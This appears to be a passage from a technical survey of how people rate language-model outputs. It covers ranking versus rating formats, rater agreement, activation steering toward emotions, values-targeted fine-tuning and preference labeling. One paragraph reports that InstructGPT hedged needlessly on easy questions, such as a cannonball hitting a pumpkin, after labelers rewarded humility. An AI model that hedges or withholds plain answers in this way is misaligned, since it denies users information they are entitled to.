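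Results for model outputs are mixed. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) compared best-worst scaling with a rating scale on summaries of news articles from two collections. In one collection, the split-half reliability of the systems' scores was 0.88 with best-worst scaling and 0.46 with the rating scale. In the other, it was 0.90 with best-worst scaling and 0.93 with the rating scale.

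Steen and Markert found that ranking summaries was more reliable than rating them when raters judged coherence, but not when they judged repetition. Most of the repetition ratings were 7 out of 7, meaning no repetition, so raters who had to rank those summaries without ties may have chosen arbitrarily. A hotel would have the same problem once its model had learned to write cheerful replies, because raters would have to choose between replies that were all as cheerful as the hotel wanted.

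### Magnitude estimation

In magnitude estimation, the rater sees a reference output with a fixed value, such as 100, and scores other outputs in proportion to it. An output that seems twice as good gets 200. The scale has no upper limit, so good outputs can't bunch up at a maximum score.

*RankME* (2018) introduced a version in which raters also judge the competing outputs relative to one another. The researchers took 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn data about restaurants into sentences, and three crowdworkers judged each output in each format. The table gives the intraclass correlations.

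| Criterion | Six-point scale | Plain magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, asked alone | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality, asked alone | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness, asked alone | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Naturalness, asked with the others | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Overall quality, asked with the others | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness, asked with the others | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

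RankME did best when workers judged one criterion at a time. Its lead was large for naturalness, which is a matter of impression, and small for informativeness, which workers could check against the data. Cheerfulness is more like naturalness, so the format may matter more for it. For overall quality, separating the questions helped more than changing the format. It raised the six-point scale's figure from 0.02 to 0.41, while switching to RankME without separating the questions raised it only to 0.10.

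Side-by-side judgments become hard to manage when there are many systems. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) used RankME for 20 systems and a baseline by showing workers five outputs at a time. An algorithm such as TrueSkill, which estimates players' skill from the results of individual matches, can then combine the partial comparisons into one ranking. When the RankME researchers tried TrueSkill on their three systems, it ranked them in the same order as the full scores did on every criterion.

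Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, tested the method on open-ended conversation. Three models wrote replies in 50 Reddit conversations. Crowdworkers judged the replies' readability and coherence in four formats, with a separate group of 40 for each format. Two formats were forms of magnitude estimation. In one, the reference was a human reply with a fixed value of 100, and workers could give scores from 0 to 999. In the other, a formula set a different reference value for each conversation. The table shows the version of the intraclass correlation that ignores differences in workers' leniency.

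| Format | Readability | Coherence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.75 | 0.83 | 33 minutes |
| Magnitude estimation, reference fixed at 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 42.8 minutes |
| Magnitude estimation, reference set by formula | 0.83 | 0.81 | 43 minutes |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.75 | 0.80 | 32.5 minutes |

The fixed reference gave the most consistent scores. If differences in leniency count as disagreement, the six-point scale falls further behind, to 0.59 for readability and 0.77 for coherence, while the figures for the other formats do not change. The 0.95 figure needs some caution, because it is the only one in the comparison that Santhanam and Shaikh mark as not significant at their chosen level.

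Magnitude estimation took about 30% longer than the six-point scale, but the extra time doesn't explain its lead. The correlations probably describe the average of all 40 workers, since they drop in almost every smaller subgroup. If so, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that using the same extra time to add 12 workers to the six-point scale would raise its correlation for readability only from 0.75 to about 0.80.

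Best-worst scaling did poorly here but well in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment, and a likely reason is that the two experiments were designed differently. Santhanam and Shaikh's workers saw only three replies at a time, so choosing the best and the worst amounted to ranking all three. Each reply was always compared with the same two others, while each of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's terms was compared with up to 24 others. Ranking also hides differences between conversations. If all three replies in one conversation are good and all three in another are dreadful, each conversation still has a first, a second and a third place. Magnitude estimation records that difference, and consistent differences between outputs raise the intraclass correlation.

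Magnitude estimation produced highly consistent scores, but it may not have measured the right things. With the reference fixed at 100, workers' scores for readability and coherence correlated at 0.79, compared with 0.10 on the six-point scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a number just seen. Workers may have formed one general impression relative to the human reply and used it for both scores. A hotel that used this format could get very consistent scores for cheerfulness that partly measured how well written the replies were.

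### Pairwise comparisons and ratings

In the most detailed test of pairwise comparison, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*) recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories. Each specialist judged the 50 paintings in one category on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first scored each painting from 1 to 5 and, after two days' rest, compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs, with ties allowed. This produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

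To measure agreement, the researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking of the 50 paintings and calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and criterion. The experts had also agreed in discussion on groups of good, medium and poor paintings. Rankings from comparisons put three paintings, one from each group, in the right order 92% of the time, against 86% for rankings from ratings.

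The experts used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. But each expert's ranking from comparisons also drew on far more judgments. On each criterion, an expert gave 50 ratings but made 612 comparisons. Each painting therefore appeared in about 24 comparisons, so errors in single judgments were more likely to cancel out.

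Zhao and colleagues ran two further checks, which they describe as equalising the number of judgments and the number of experts. They first converted the ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of the converted results, compared with 42.4% of the direct comparisons. This check measures agreement one pair at a time, so averaging over many comparisons can't explain the gap. They also varied the panel size. The ranking from a single expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's, while the ranking from a single expert's ratings correlated at 0.791. With three experts, the correlations were 0.947 and 0.910.

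The comparison format itself seems to help, though familiarity may have helped too, because the experts had already studied every painting before they began comparing. Neither check equalised expert time, which was about 108 hours for the comparisons and about 7 for the ratings.

Hiring more experts to give ratings would probably have been cheaper. Two experts' rankings correlated at an average of 0.62 when they came from ratings and 0.74 when they came from comparisons. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five experts has a reliability of 0.89 with ratings and 0.93 with comparisons. Nine experts giving ratings would match the five giving comparisons, and would need about 13 hours in total instead of 108. Comparisons make more sense when experts are scarce but have plenty of time. A sparser design would also take less time. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*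 scored 50 items with only 50 sets of four, so each item appeared just four times, and scores depend a good deal on chance even with eight appearances per item.

In a much smaller study, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed eight people answering ten questions in each of three formats. On average, rating how well a caption fitted its image took 10.16 seconds, choosing the better-matched of two image-caption pairs took 9.45, and choosing the better of two captions for the same image took 9.52. The researchers acknowledge that comparing had no significant advantage, and point out that it involves about twice as much reading. They also cite a study of art in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10. The painting experts needed 12 to 46 seconds per painting and 21 to 28 seconds per pair, depending on the expert, so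 the time saved by comparing varies a lot with the task.

Agreement was also higher for comparisons in Minni and colleagues' study. Participants agreed with each other 95% of the time when comparing captions for different images and 90% of the time when comparing captions for the same image. When the researchers converted ratings into choices, leaving out ties, agreement was 85%. But many of the pairs with different images were easy. The captions in those pairs differed in quality by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale, according to earlier ratings from other people, while any two of the ten captions that participants rated differed by an average of only 1.39. The same-image pairs are a fairer test because their average gap was 1.16, and agreement on them was still higher than for ratings. This is only weak evidence, since it comes from ten questions and eight people.

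Minni and colleagues also trained one model on 9,988 average ratings and another on 9,988 comparisons. People didn't make these comparisons directly. The researchers derived each one from two average ratings. The two models predicted people's ratings of new captions almost equally well, which the researchers present as a promising way to reduce annotation costs. Each average drew on about four ratings, however, so the comparisons were probably less noisy than a single person's choices would be.

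### Whether ratings and comparisons give the same answer

Consistency within a format matters less if formats disagree about which output is better. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that two formats gave different verdicts on 59.4% of 500 pairs of language model answers. One group of 13 crowdworkers scored each answer singly from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and a different group of 13 compared the answers in pairs. The researchers converted the scores into wins and ties so that they could compare the two formats.

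Most of these mismatches were mild. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, but that is about a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner.

Different workers used each format, so much of the mismatch may be ordinary disagreement between people. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the comparison format, they gave half credit if only one side called a tie. By that rule, agreement between a fourth worker and the majority of three others was 62.7%. Applying the same rule to the figures for agreement between ratings and comparisons gives 63.1%. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because pooled judgments from two groups should agree more often than one worker agrees with a group. Even so, the format probably accounts for much less of the disagreement than the headline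 figure suggests.

Another of their results fits this interpretation. The researchers compared scores for pairs of answers shown together with scores for answers shown singly. The verdicts from the two formats differed on 58% of 500 pairs, although both used the same 1-to-7 scale.

The choice of format can still change the apparent result of a study. Bansal and colleagues used feedback from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train two automatic graders, one on ratings and one on comparisons. Each grader chose the best of 64 answers to each of 553 prompts. When human judges compared the chosen answers with those of another model, the grader trained on comparisons raised the share of wins by 11.2 percentage points over picking answers at random, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When human judges rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the grader trained on comparisons and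 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. The grader trained on comparisons no longer had a clear lead, though the difference was too small to show that the other grader was better.

Bansal and colleagues asked about overall quality, so raters could weigh accuracy against style differently in each format. A narrow definition of cheerfulness would leave less room for that. A hotel could check this by having the same raters judge a small batch of replies in both formats, then reading the replies where the results conflict.

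### Putting comparisons on a scale

Comparisons rank outputs but can't show whether any of them meets the target. If the four terms in the worked example were "sad", "gloomy", "miserable" and "wretched", the best would still score close to +1 and the worst close to −1. The problem is worse when a hotel wants replies with a cheerfulness of 4 rather than 5, because raters asked to pick the more cheerful reply will keep choosing ones that are too cheerful.

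Zhao and colleagues' remedy was to tie the comparisons to a few trusted ratings. For each category and criterion, they chose three to six paintings on whose scores the experts agreed closely, at levels 2, 3 and 4. These served as anchors. They then scored all the paintings with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. Every painting starts at 1,500 points. If q is a painting's current points and s is a constant that sets the spread, the expected result of a comparison between A and B is

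expected result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q_A − q_B)/s))

and the update is

new q_A = q_A + 32 × (actual result − expected result)

where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If two paintings have equal points, the expected result is 0.5, so the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A win over a much stronger painting earns nearly 32. Comparisons that involve an anchor use a multiplier of 6 instead of 32, so that anchors move less. After each pass through all the comparisons, the program also moves every anchor 15% of the way back towards the points that correspond to its rating. Finally, a curve fitted to the anchors converts points into scores between 1 and 5.

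The researchers tested the anchors' effect by also scoring the paintings with a second statistical method. Without anchors, the two methods ranked the paintings almost identically, with a correlation of 0.999, but their scores differed by an average of 0.28 points. With anchors, the average difference was 0.16 points.

Anchored scores are only as valid as the ratings behind the anchors. Both methods used the same anchors, so they could agree even if an anchor had the wrong score. If the hotel used its polite but flat breakfast reply as an anchor at level 4, the raters' mistake would affect every other score. The hotel would do better to choose anchors that it has checked against its written definition. It could then have raters compare new replies with an anchor at level 4 and say whether each is less cheerful, about as cheerful or more cheerful. Replies about as cheerful as the anchor meet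 the target.

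## Three studies that rated outputs against a stated target

A hotel that wants cheerful replies can give its raters a written definition of cheerfulness, ask them how much joy a reply conveys, or show them an ideal reply and ask how close each output comes. Researchers have published evaluations of all three kinds. Their targets were a set of values, a named emotion and an example headline.

### Values written as position statements

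In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison tried to change how OpenAI's GPT-3 answered sensitive questions. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the study is an early, well-documented case of rating outputs against written values.

Solaiman and Dennison chose eight categories of sensitive topics and wrote a position statement for each. On health, the model should not diagnose conditions or recommend treatments, and should oppose unconventional medicine as a substitute for standard medicine. On human characteristics, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. On terrorism, it should oppose terrorist acts and threats. A professional writer then answered 80 questions following these positions, and Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers.

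They compared three versions of GPT-3. The base model had no extra training, and the values-targeted model was trained on the 80 answers. The control model was trained on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia articles that expressed no particular position. It was included to test whether good writing alone would improve the answers.

Each model answered five test questions per category, three times each. Three raters scored every answer from 1 (no match with the position) to 5 (the best match). They used a guide to the positions, saw the answers in random order and did not know which model had written them.

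The design implies 8 × 5 × 3 = 120 answers and 360 ratings per model. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), also gives 120 answers. Eight sizes of GPT-3 in three versions each made 24 models, for a total of 2,880 answers and 8,640 ratings, not counting an earlier round that guided revisions to the training set.

The average ratings for the largest models were as follows.

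| Category | Base model | Values-targeted model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Political opinion and destabilisation | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
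| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

The average across categories rose from 2.88 to 3.92, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. Solaiman and Dennison report significant improvement in every category, but the gains for sexual activity and terrorism are small for a test of this size. Each average covers 15 answers with three ratings each. If the scores varied as much as in the hotel example, with a variance of 0.40 between outputs and 0.50 from noise, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.27. The gain for terrorism is smaller than this standard error, while six of the eight gains are about four times the standard error or more.

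Solaiman and Dennison also report that the values-targeted models scored significantly higher than the control models, whose ratings they show only in graphs. This makes it unlikely that good prose alone explains the gains. But the values-targeted models were trained on answers to questions, while the control models were trained on passages from news reports and encyclopedias, so some of the gain may come from learning to give a direct answer. Of the 80 training questions, 70 were on broad topics such as statistics and housing policy. A control model trained on neutral answers to questions like these would have separated the effect of the format from that of the values.

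#### What the scores meant

Solaiman and Dennison printed the sample answers whose scores were closest to each model's average in a category, and some of these samples cast doubt on the ratings. On whether terrorist attacks can be justified, the base model's sample answer was yes, while the values-targeted model's was that no moral or ethical grounds exist. The base model's answer contradicts the stated position, yet the averages these two answers were chosen to represent are almost the same, at 3.26 and 3.47.

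The samples on cancer raise a similar problem. The base model recommended eating a lot of meat and fat, and disparaged what medical schools teach about nutrition. This response violates the position on health, but it represents an average rating of 3.20, slightly above the middle of the scale.

Raters may have drifted from the guide, or given middling scores to answers that confused them. They may also have disagreed sharply, since scores of 1, 4 and 5 have the same average (3.33) as scores of 3, 3 and 4. An agreement coefficient would help to distinguish these cases, but Solaiman and Dennison report none, saying only that matching a position is subjective and difficult, and that opinions and ratings varied. In the published version, they explain that they used three raters so that one could break ties, which makes sense for a yes-or-no vote but doesn't make an average of three scores from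 1 to 5 reliable.

A high score can also hide a serious fault in an otherwise good answer when a single score covers the whole position. In the abuse category, one question came from a child whose teacher was sexually abusing them. The values-targeted model's sample answer, chosen to represent an average of 3.93, recognised the abuse and suggested telling a trusted adult or the police. It also told the child to be grateful for having a choice, which Solaiman and Dennison call actively harmful.

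Several of the positions combine two or more requirements, so raters had to decide how much each one counted. The values-targeted model's sample answer about cancer told the user to see a doctor but also listed possible treatments, which comes close to medical advice. One rater might give this answer a 5 and another a 3. Separate questions about diagnosis, treatment advice and unconventional medicine would have shown which requirement the model had failed to meet.

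Some questions didn't require taking a position. A plain account of why people hijack planes neither supports nor opposes terrorism, so a rater has no obvious score to give it. This may partly explain why the terrorism averages were so close together.

#### The raters and the questions

Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters, chose and trained the people who scored the answers. Among the raters, 48% were women, 50% were men and 2% gave another gender; 74% were white, 12% Asian, 8% Hispanic or Latino and 6% Black. They were aged 18 to 54, and 77% were between 25 and 44. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a critique of the values built into GPT-3, uses these figures to argue that the panel should have been more diverse, and adds that the process takes a lot of labour, time and money.

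In principle, the raters' backgrounds should matter less here than in an opinion survey, because they were comparing answers with a guide. But the guide left much to their judgment, and a rater deciding whether a standard of beauty is "unhealthy" will probably draw on personal experience. A more diverse panel would not have made the target less American, because the positions reflected US and international human rights law.

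All 40 test questions probed for weaknesses, so the averages don't describe how the models handled ordinary requests. Only six of the 40 had close counterparts in the training set, which is some evidence that the models had learned more than a few stock answers. Solaiman and Dennison used a separate set of questions when they revised the training data, and kept the test questions for the end. A hotel that keeps rewriting its instructions after reading the same guest messages should also keep separate messages for a final test, or its instructions will suit only the messages it has been reading.

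### An emotion named on a slider

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, tested whether readers notice when researchers alter the emotion in a model's writing. They used activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers, called activations, while it writes. To steer towards joy, they fed a language model Reddit comments that people had labelled as joyful and averaged the activations in each layer. They then subtracted the average for comments with other labels, which left a "style vector" for joy. As the model wrote, they added the vector to its activations:

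new activations = old activations + λ × style vector

The steering strength, λ, ran from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05. The researchers went no higher because stronger steering had often produced incoherent text in earlier trials.

The study used 19 prompts, such as requests to describe a piece of art or to write a letter to one's parents. For each prompt, the model wrote a text for each of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise) at each of eight strengths. This produced 48 texts per prompt, although the six unsteered ones were identical.

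The 190 raters each judged the 48 texts for one prompt in random order, which took 65 minutes on average and paid £7.50. Every prompt had ten raters, five women and five men. For each text, they set six sliders for the strength of six emotions and a seventh for comprehensibility, all from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1. In total, they rated texts 9,120 times, which produced 63,840 slider scores. Diallo and colleagues mention "over 7,000" ratings, probably because they leave out the unsteered texts, which would make 190 × 42 = 7,980.

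#### The screening test

The researchers recruited 227 people and excluded 37 for failing a screening test or finishing suspiciously fast. In the test, participants used the same sliders to rate five short accounts of emotional experiences, one each for joy, fear, sadness, disgust and anger. To pass, they had to rate the known emotion highest, or within half a point of the highest, for at least three of the five accounts.

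This is a sensible check that raters can do the task, since it uses the same scale as the study, but the half-point margin makes it lenient. Taken literally, the rule would pass someone who set all six sliders to the same value. The test also contained no account of surprise, because the collection it came from had none, so it didn't show whether raters could recognise surprise in a text.

Screening also limits the conclusions. The remaining raters were native English speakers who could usually identify a text's intended emotion, so they probably agreed with one another more than a random group of readers would.

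#### How far the emotions rose

The table gives the average rating of each target emotion without steering and at the highest steering strength. It also gives the intraclass correlation for one rater and for the average of ten raters.

| Target emotion | Unsteered | Highest strength | Reliability, one rater | Reliability, ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
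| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Disgust and fear rose most, while surprise didn't rise. Joy started higher than the others because the unsteered texts were already fairly cheerful, and it peaked at 4.63 at a strength just below the highest.

Every rater saw the same unsteered text six times, once as the baseline for each emotion. Across these repeats, average joy ranged only from 2.39 to 2.57 and average sadness from 1.12 to 1.35, so raters' moods or slips can't explain the large increases. The repeats could also have shown how consistent each rater was, but Diallo and colleagues report only agreement between raters.

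The averages are less reliable because each one combines 190 ratings of only 19 texts, one per prompt. When the researchers steered towards anger, the average anger rating rose to 1.97 at a strength of 0.10, dropped to 1.63 at 0.15 and then rose again. A few unusual texts could have caused this dip.

#### Effect sizes

In their abstract, Diallo and colleagues say steering had the strongest effects for disgust (0.616) and fear (0.540). These figures are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that one factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. However, the full results show that the factor in both cases is the target emotion. For example, 0.616 describes how much ratings of disgust depended on whether the researchers were steering towards disgust, joy or something else, averaged over all steering strengths.

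The effects of steering strength are much smaller: 0.291 for disgust, 0.223 for joy, 0.113 for fear, 0.097 for anger, 0.068 for sadness and 0.043 for surprise. These figures are also flawed, because they average over all six target emotions. Stronger steering raises disgust in texts steered towards disgust but lowers it in texts steered towards joy, so the two changes partly cancel out.

The most relevant figure is the interaction between the two factors, which measures how far the effect of strength depends on the target. It is 0.238 for disgust, 0.179 for fear, 0.125 for joy, 0.117 for anger, 0.098 for sadness and 0.013 for surprise. All of these effects are statistically significant, even those for surprise, where ratings fell when the researchers tried to raise them. With so many ratings, a result can be significant without being useful, and the averages show the outcome more plainly.

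#### Emotion and comprehensibility

Stronger steering also made the texts harder to understand.

| Strength | Disgust rating | Comprehensibility when steering towards disgust | Fear rating | Comprehensibility when steering towards fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
| 0.20 | 3.21 | 4.97 | 2.53 | 5.43 |
| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
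| 0.35 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, which keeps the texts clear. At that strength, disgust reaches only 1.98 out of 7, so readers would notice at most a hint of it. The headline rating of 4.86 comes from texts that people could barely follow. For fear, a strength of 0.25 looks like a better compromise because it raises the rating to 4.03 and lowers comprehensibility by only about half a point. The researchers could see these trade-offs only because they asked about comprehensibility separately.

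Rating all six emotions was useful too. Steering towards disgust at a strength of 0.25 raised the disgust rating to 4.54, but also raised anger from 1.00 to 2.97. If raters had scored only disgust, the steering would have looked more precise than it was. For the same reason, a hotel that rates cheerfulness might also rate sarcasm or pushiness.

#### Reliability

Diallo and colleagues describe agreement between raters as high, with a range of 0.71 to 0.87. Those figures are for the average of ten raters and leave out surprise. For one rater, the range is 0.24 to 0.43. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.49 to 0.69 for the average of three raters. A developer who copied this task with the usual three raters would get much noisier scores for individual texts than the published range suggests.

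Reliability for surprise was only 0.28 even with ten raters, perhaps because steering hardly changed how surprising the texts were. The researchers calculated reliability separately for each prompt and emotion, over the eight texts of increasing strength, and it is low when those texts hardly differ, even if the raters are careful. The raters' scores for the other emotions show that they could use the sliders.

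Raters who failed to recognise surprise could have produced the same pattern, and the screening test doesn't rule that out. But the researchers also scored the texts with an automatic classifier, and those scores showed little or no increase in surprise either, so the simplest explanation is that the steering failed.

#### The automatic classifier

For each emotion, Diallo and colleagues correlated the average human rating with the average classifier score across the eight strengths. The correlations were 0.985 for disgust, 0.973 for fear, 0.971 for sadness, 0.813 for joy, 0.758 for anger and 0.157 for surprise, with a mean of 0.776. This mean measures agreement about emotion, although the abstract presents it as agreement about text quality. The model that had written the texts, rather than the classifier, scored their comprehensibility.

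Each correlation compares only eight pairs of averages, so it shows that human and classifier scores tended to rise together as steering grew stronger, but not whether the classifier can score a single text accurately. Scores can also correlate highly while differing greatly in level. People gave the unsteered texts 2.57 for joy, while the classifier gave them almost none. A hotel using this classifier might conclude that its replies were cheerless when guests found them moderately cheerful.

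### An example to match

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, studied steerability, meaning how well users can guide a model towards an output they have in mind. A user may fail because the model can't produce the output, or because it can but the user can't get it to. The researchers separate these causes with a simple sum:

total shortfall = (best possible output − best output the model can produce) + (best output the model can produce − output the user got)

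To isolate the second part, they asked a language model to rewrite a news headline in a particular style and tone, and used the result as the target. Each participant saw the original headline and the target, and had five attempts to write instructions that would make the same model turn the original into the target. Participants could not use any word that appeared in the target but not in the original, which stopped them from dictating the answer.

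The study used five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 118 goal headlines. Sixty-two people wrote instructions, and a separate group of 70 judged the results. The judges imagined wanting the goal headline and receiving the generated one, then rated how satisfied they would be from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied). They also judged whether an instruction writer's last headline was closer to the goal than the first. The two tasks produced 2,030 ratings.

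Raters were very satisfied with generated headlines 17% of the time, or 18% according to the detailed results. The average satisfaction was 2.54, almost exactly the middle of the scale, so the share of top scores makes the results look worse than the average does. The five models' averages ranged from 2.48 to 2.65, with standard errors of 0.06 to 0.08, so they are too close to rank the models.

More attempts didn't help. Raters judged the last headline to be closer to the goal than the first one 47% of the time, which is about chance. In one case, the goal was "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant's first attempt produced "Recent Analysis Suggests Novel Patterns in Gandolfini Heir's Artistic Evolution: A Critical Examination". The fifth produced "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character",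 which added the son's first name but no longer had the academic tone.

#### What low satisfaction means

These ratings reflect the participant's skill, the model's response and the ban on certain words, which made the task harder than ordinary use. A headline could match the participant's instructions perfectly and still score 1 because the instructions described the goal badly, so the ratings don't measure how well the models followed instructions.

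The study also did not measure the highest score participants could realistically reach. Language models choose words partly at random, so the instruction that created the goal headline might produce a different headline the next time. If raters had scored a few of those repeats against the goal headline, the researchers would know how far below that maximum the participants fell.

Vafa and colleagues went further in separating these causes, using the same kind of task in a larger experiment with ten image models, 554 goal images and 277 participants. Raters were unsatisfied with 60% of the attempts and very satisfied with 10%. The researchers also showed raters a participant's instructions next to both the goal image and the image those instructions had produced, and asked which image the words described better. Raters chose the goal image for 54% of first attempts, which suggests that the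 model was the source of the problem in those cases. A hotel could ask a similar question about replies its staff had rejected, to find out whether its instructions or the model needed work.

The picture study also helped raters learn its 10-point similarity scale. Raters saw all five attempts at the same goal one after another, which made it easier to score them consistently. They also saw at least one exact copy of the goal, which showed them what a 10 looked like.

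Vafa and colleagues give standard errors but no agreement coefficient for either experiment. They repeated the picture analysis with two automatic similarity measures and found patterns consistent with the human ratings. That supports their conclusions about the image models but doesn't show how often two people would give the same headline the same score.

### What each target asks of raters

| Study | What raters judged | Scale | Agreement reported |
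|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and Dennison | Match with a written position | 1 to 5 | None |
| Diallo and colleagues | Strength of six named emotions | 0 to 7 | 0.05 to 0.43 for one rater |
| Vafa and colleagues | Satisfaction with a headline in place of the goal | 1 to 4 | None |

Rating against written values is mostly interpretation. Raters have to learn a guide, decide which parts apply to the output and weigh them against each other. They may also need outside knowledge, for instance to tell whether a medical claim is a diagnosis. But the developer can dispute a score by pointing to the guide. If a rater gives a 3 to an answer that justifies terrorism, either the rater has made a mistake or the guide needs rewriting.

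Rating an emotion requires less preparation, because raters already know what "joy" means. Diallo and colleagues gave no definitions and asked only what intensity raters would assign to the text. Raters relied on their own sense of the word and of what counts as a 4, which probably explains some of the low agreement between individuals. A developer can't easily call any of those scores wrong, but can average scores from more raters or add a definition, which would make the task more like judging values.

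Giving raters an example removes the need to define the target, but they must then decide which similarities matter. One rater may care most about a headline's academic tone and another about whether it names the son. Asking about satisfaction leaves that choice to them. An example also narrows the target, since an equally good but different headline counts as a failure.

This makes examples a poor target for a general quality such as cheerfulness. Suppose the hotel shows raters a delighted reply about the view and asks how closely a reply about parking resembles it. Even a cheerful reply about parking will differ because the subject does. The hotel would need an ideal reply for every guest message, and raters would still mark down cheerful replies that were worded differently. It would do better to ask how cheerful each reply is, using sliders like Diallo and colleagues', with a short written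 definition for doubtful cases. An example is more useful when the hotel wants something specific, such as a confirmation message that follows the house style.

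## Agreement among people who label training data

Those three studies used ratings to test finished models. When a developer trains a model on ratings instead, the model learns the raters' interpretation of the target, including their mistakes. Usually, a reward model learns to predict the raters' judgments and then guides the training, so the target's written definition affects the trained model only through the raters.

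*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the trained model hedged on easy questions. In one case it replied that nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims. They suspect that labelers therefore favoured answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned to reward hedging.

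### Choosing the happiest of four texts

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, a now-obsolete OpenAI model, to continue passages from books in a chosen style. Labelers from the data company Scale AI read a passage with four possible continuations, each about a sentence long. They picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other.

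Labelers received short instructions. For happiness, they were to consider the mood of the characters, narrator and events, and to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. For descriptiveness, they were to count only physical details. They also studied about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labeled, so they learned part of the definition only from examples.

In an earlier version of the task, labelers gave scores from 1 to 10. Ziegler and colleagues dropped this version because people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Two good labelers often used the scale differently, and labelers changed their standards as the model improved. Many scores also clustered at values such as 7 and 8, which let careless labelers pass quality checks by always entering a typical score.

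To measure agreement, two of the researchers labeled 100 sets of four texts that five hired labelers had also judged. They did this for the happiness task and for a separate task, choosing the best summary of a Reddit post. The table shows how often two people picked the same text.

| Pair | Happiest continuation | Best summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
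| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |

The paper's main text gives different figures for agreement between a researcher and a labeler, 38% for happiness and 46% for summaries. The appendix gives those figures for agreement between two labelers, so the main text probably quotes the wrong row.

Despite this disagreement, 5,000 labels were enough to change the model's style. The researchers had the trained and original models continue 1,024 new passages, and three labelers judged each set of continuations. The majority preferred the trained model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. Models trained on 20,000 labels did about as well. For happiness, labelers also preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time over one trained using an automatic classifier of product reviews.

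### Why noisy labels can train a model

Agreement of 38% sounds close to guesswork, but it is compatible with a clear signal. Suppose one continuation in each set is the happiest, every labeler picks it with probability q, and mistakes fall equally on the other three. Two labelers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²/3

which equals 0.38 when q is 0.56. Each of the other continuations gets about 15% of the choices, so the happiest one wins nearly four times as often as any rival. Over thousands of sets, happy wording keeps turning up among the winners, while random slips favour no particular wording.

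The same reasoning works for pairs. If raters prefer the better text with probability p, and a fraction e of the labels are then flipped at random, the better text wins with probability

0.5 + (p − 0.5) × (1 − 2e)

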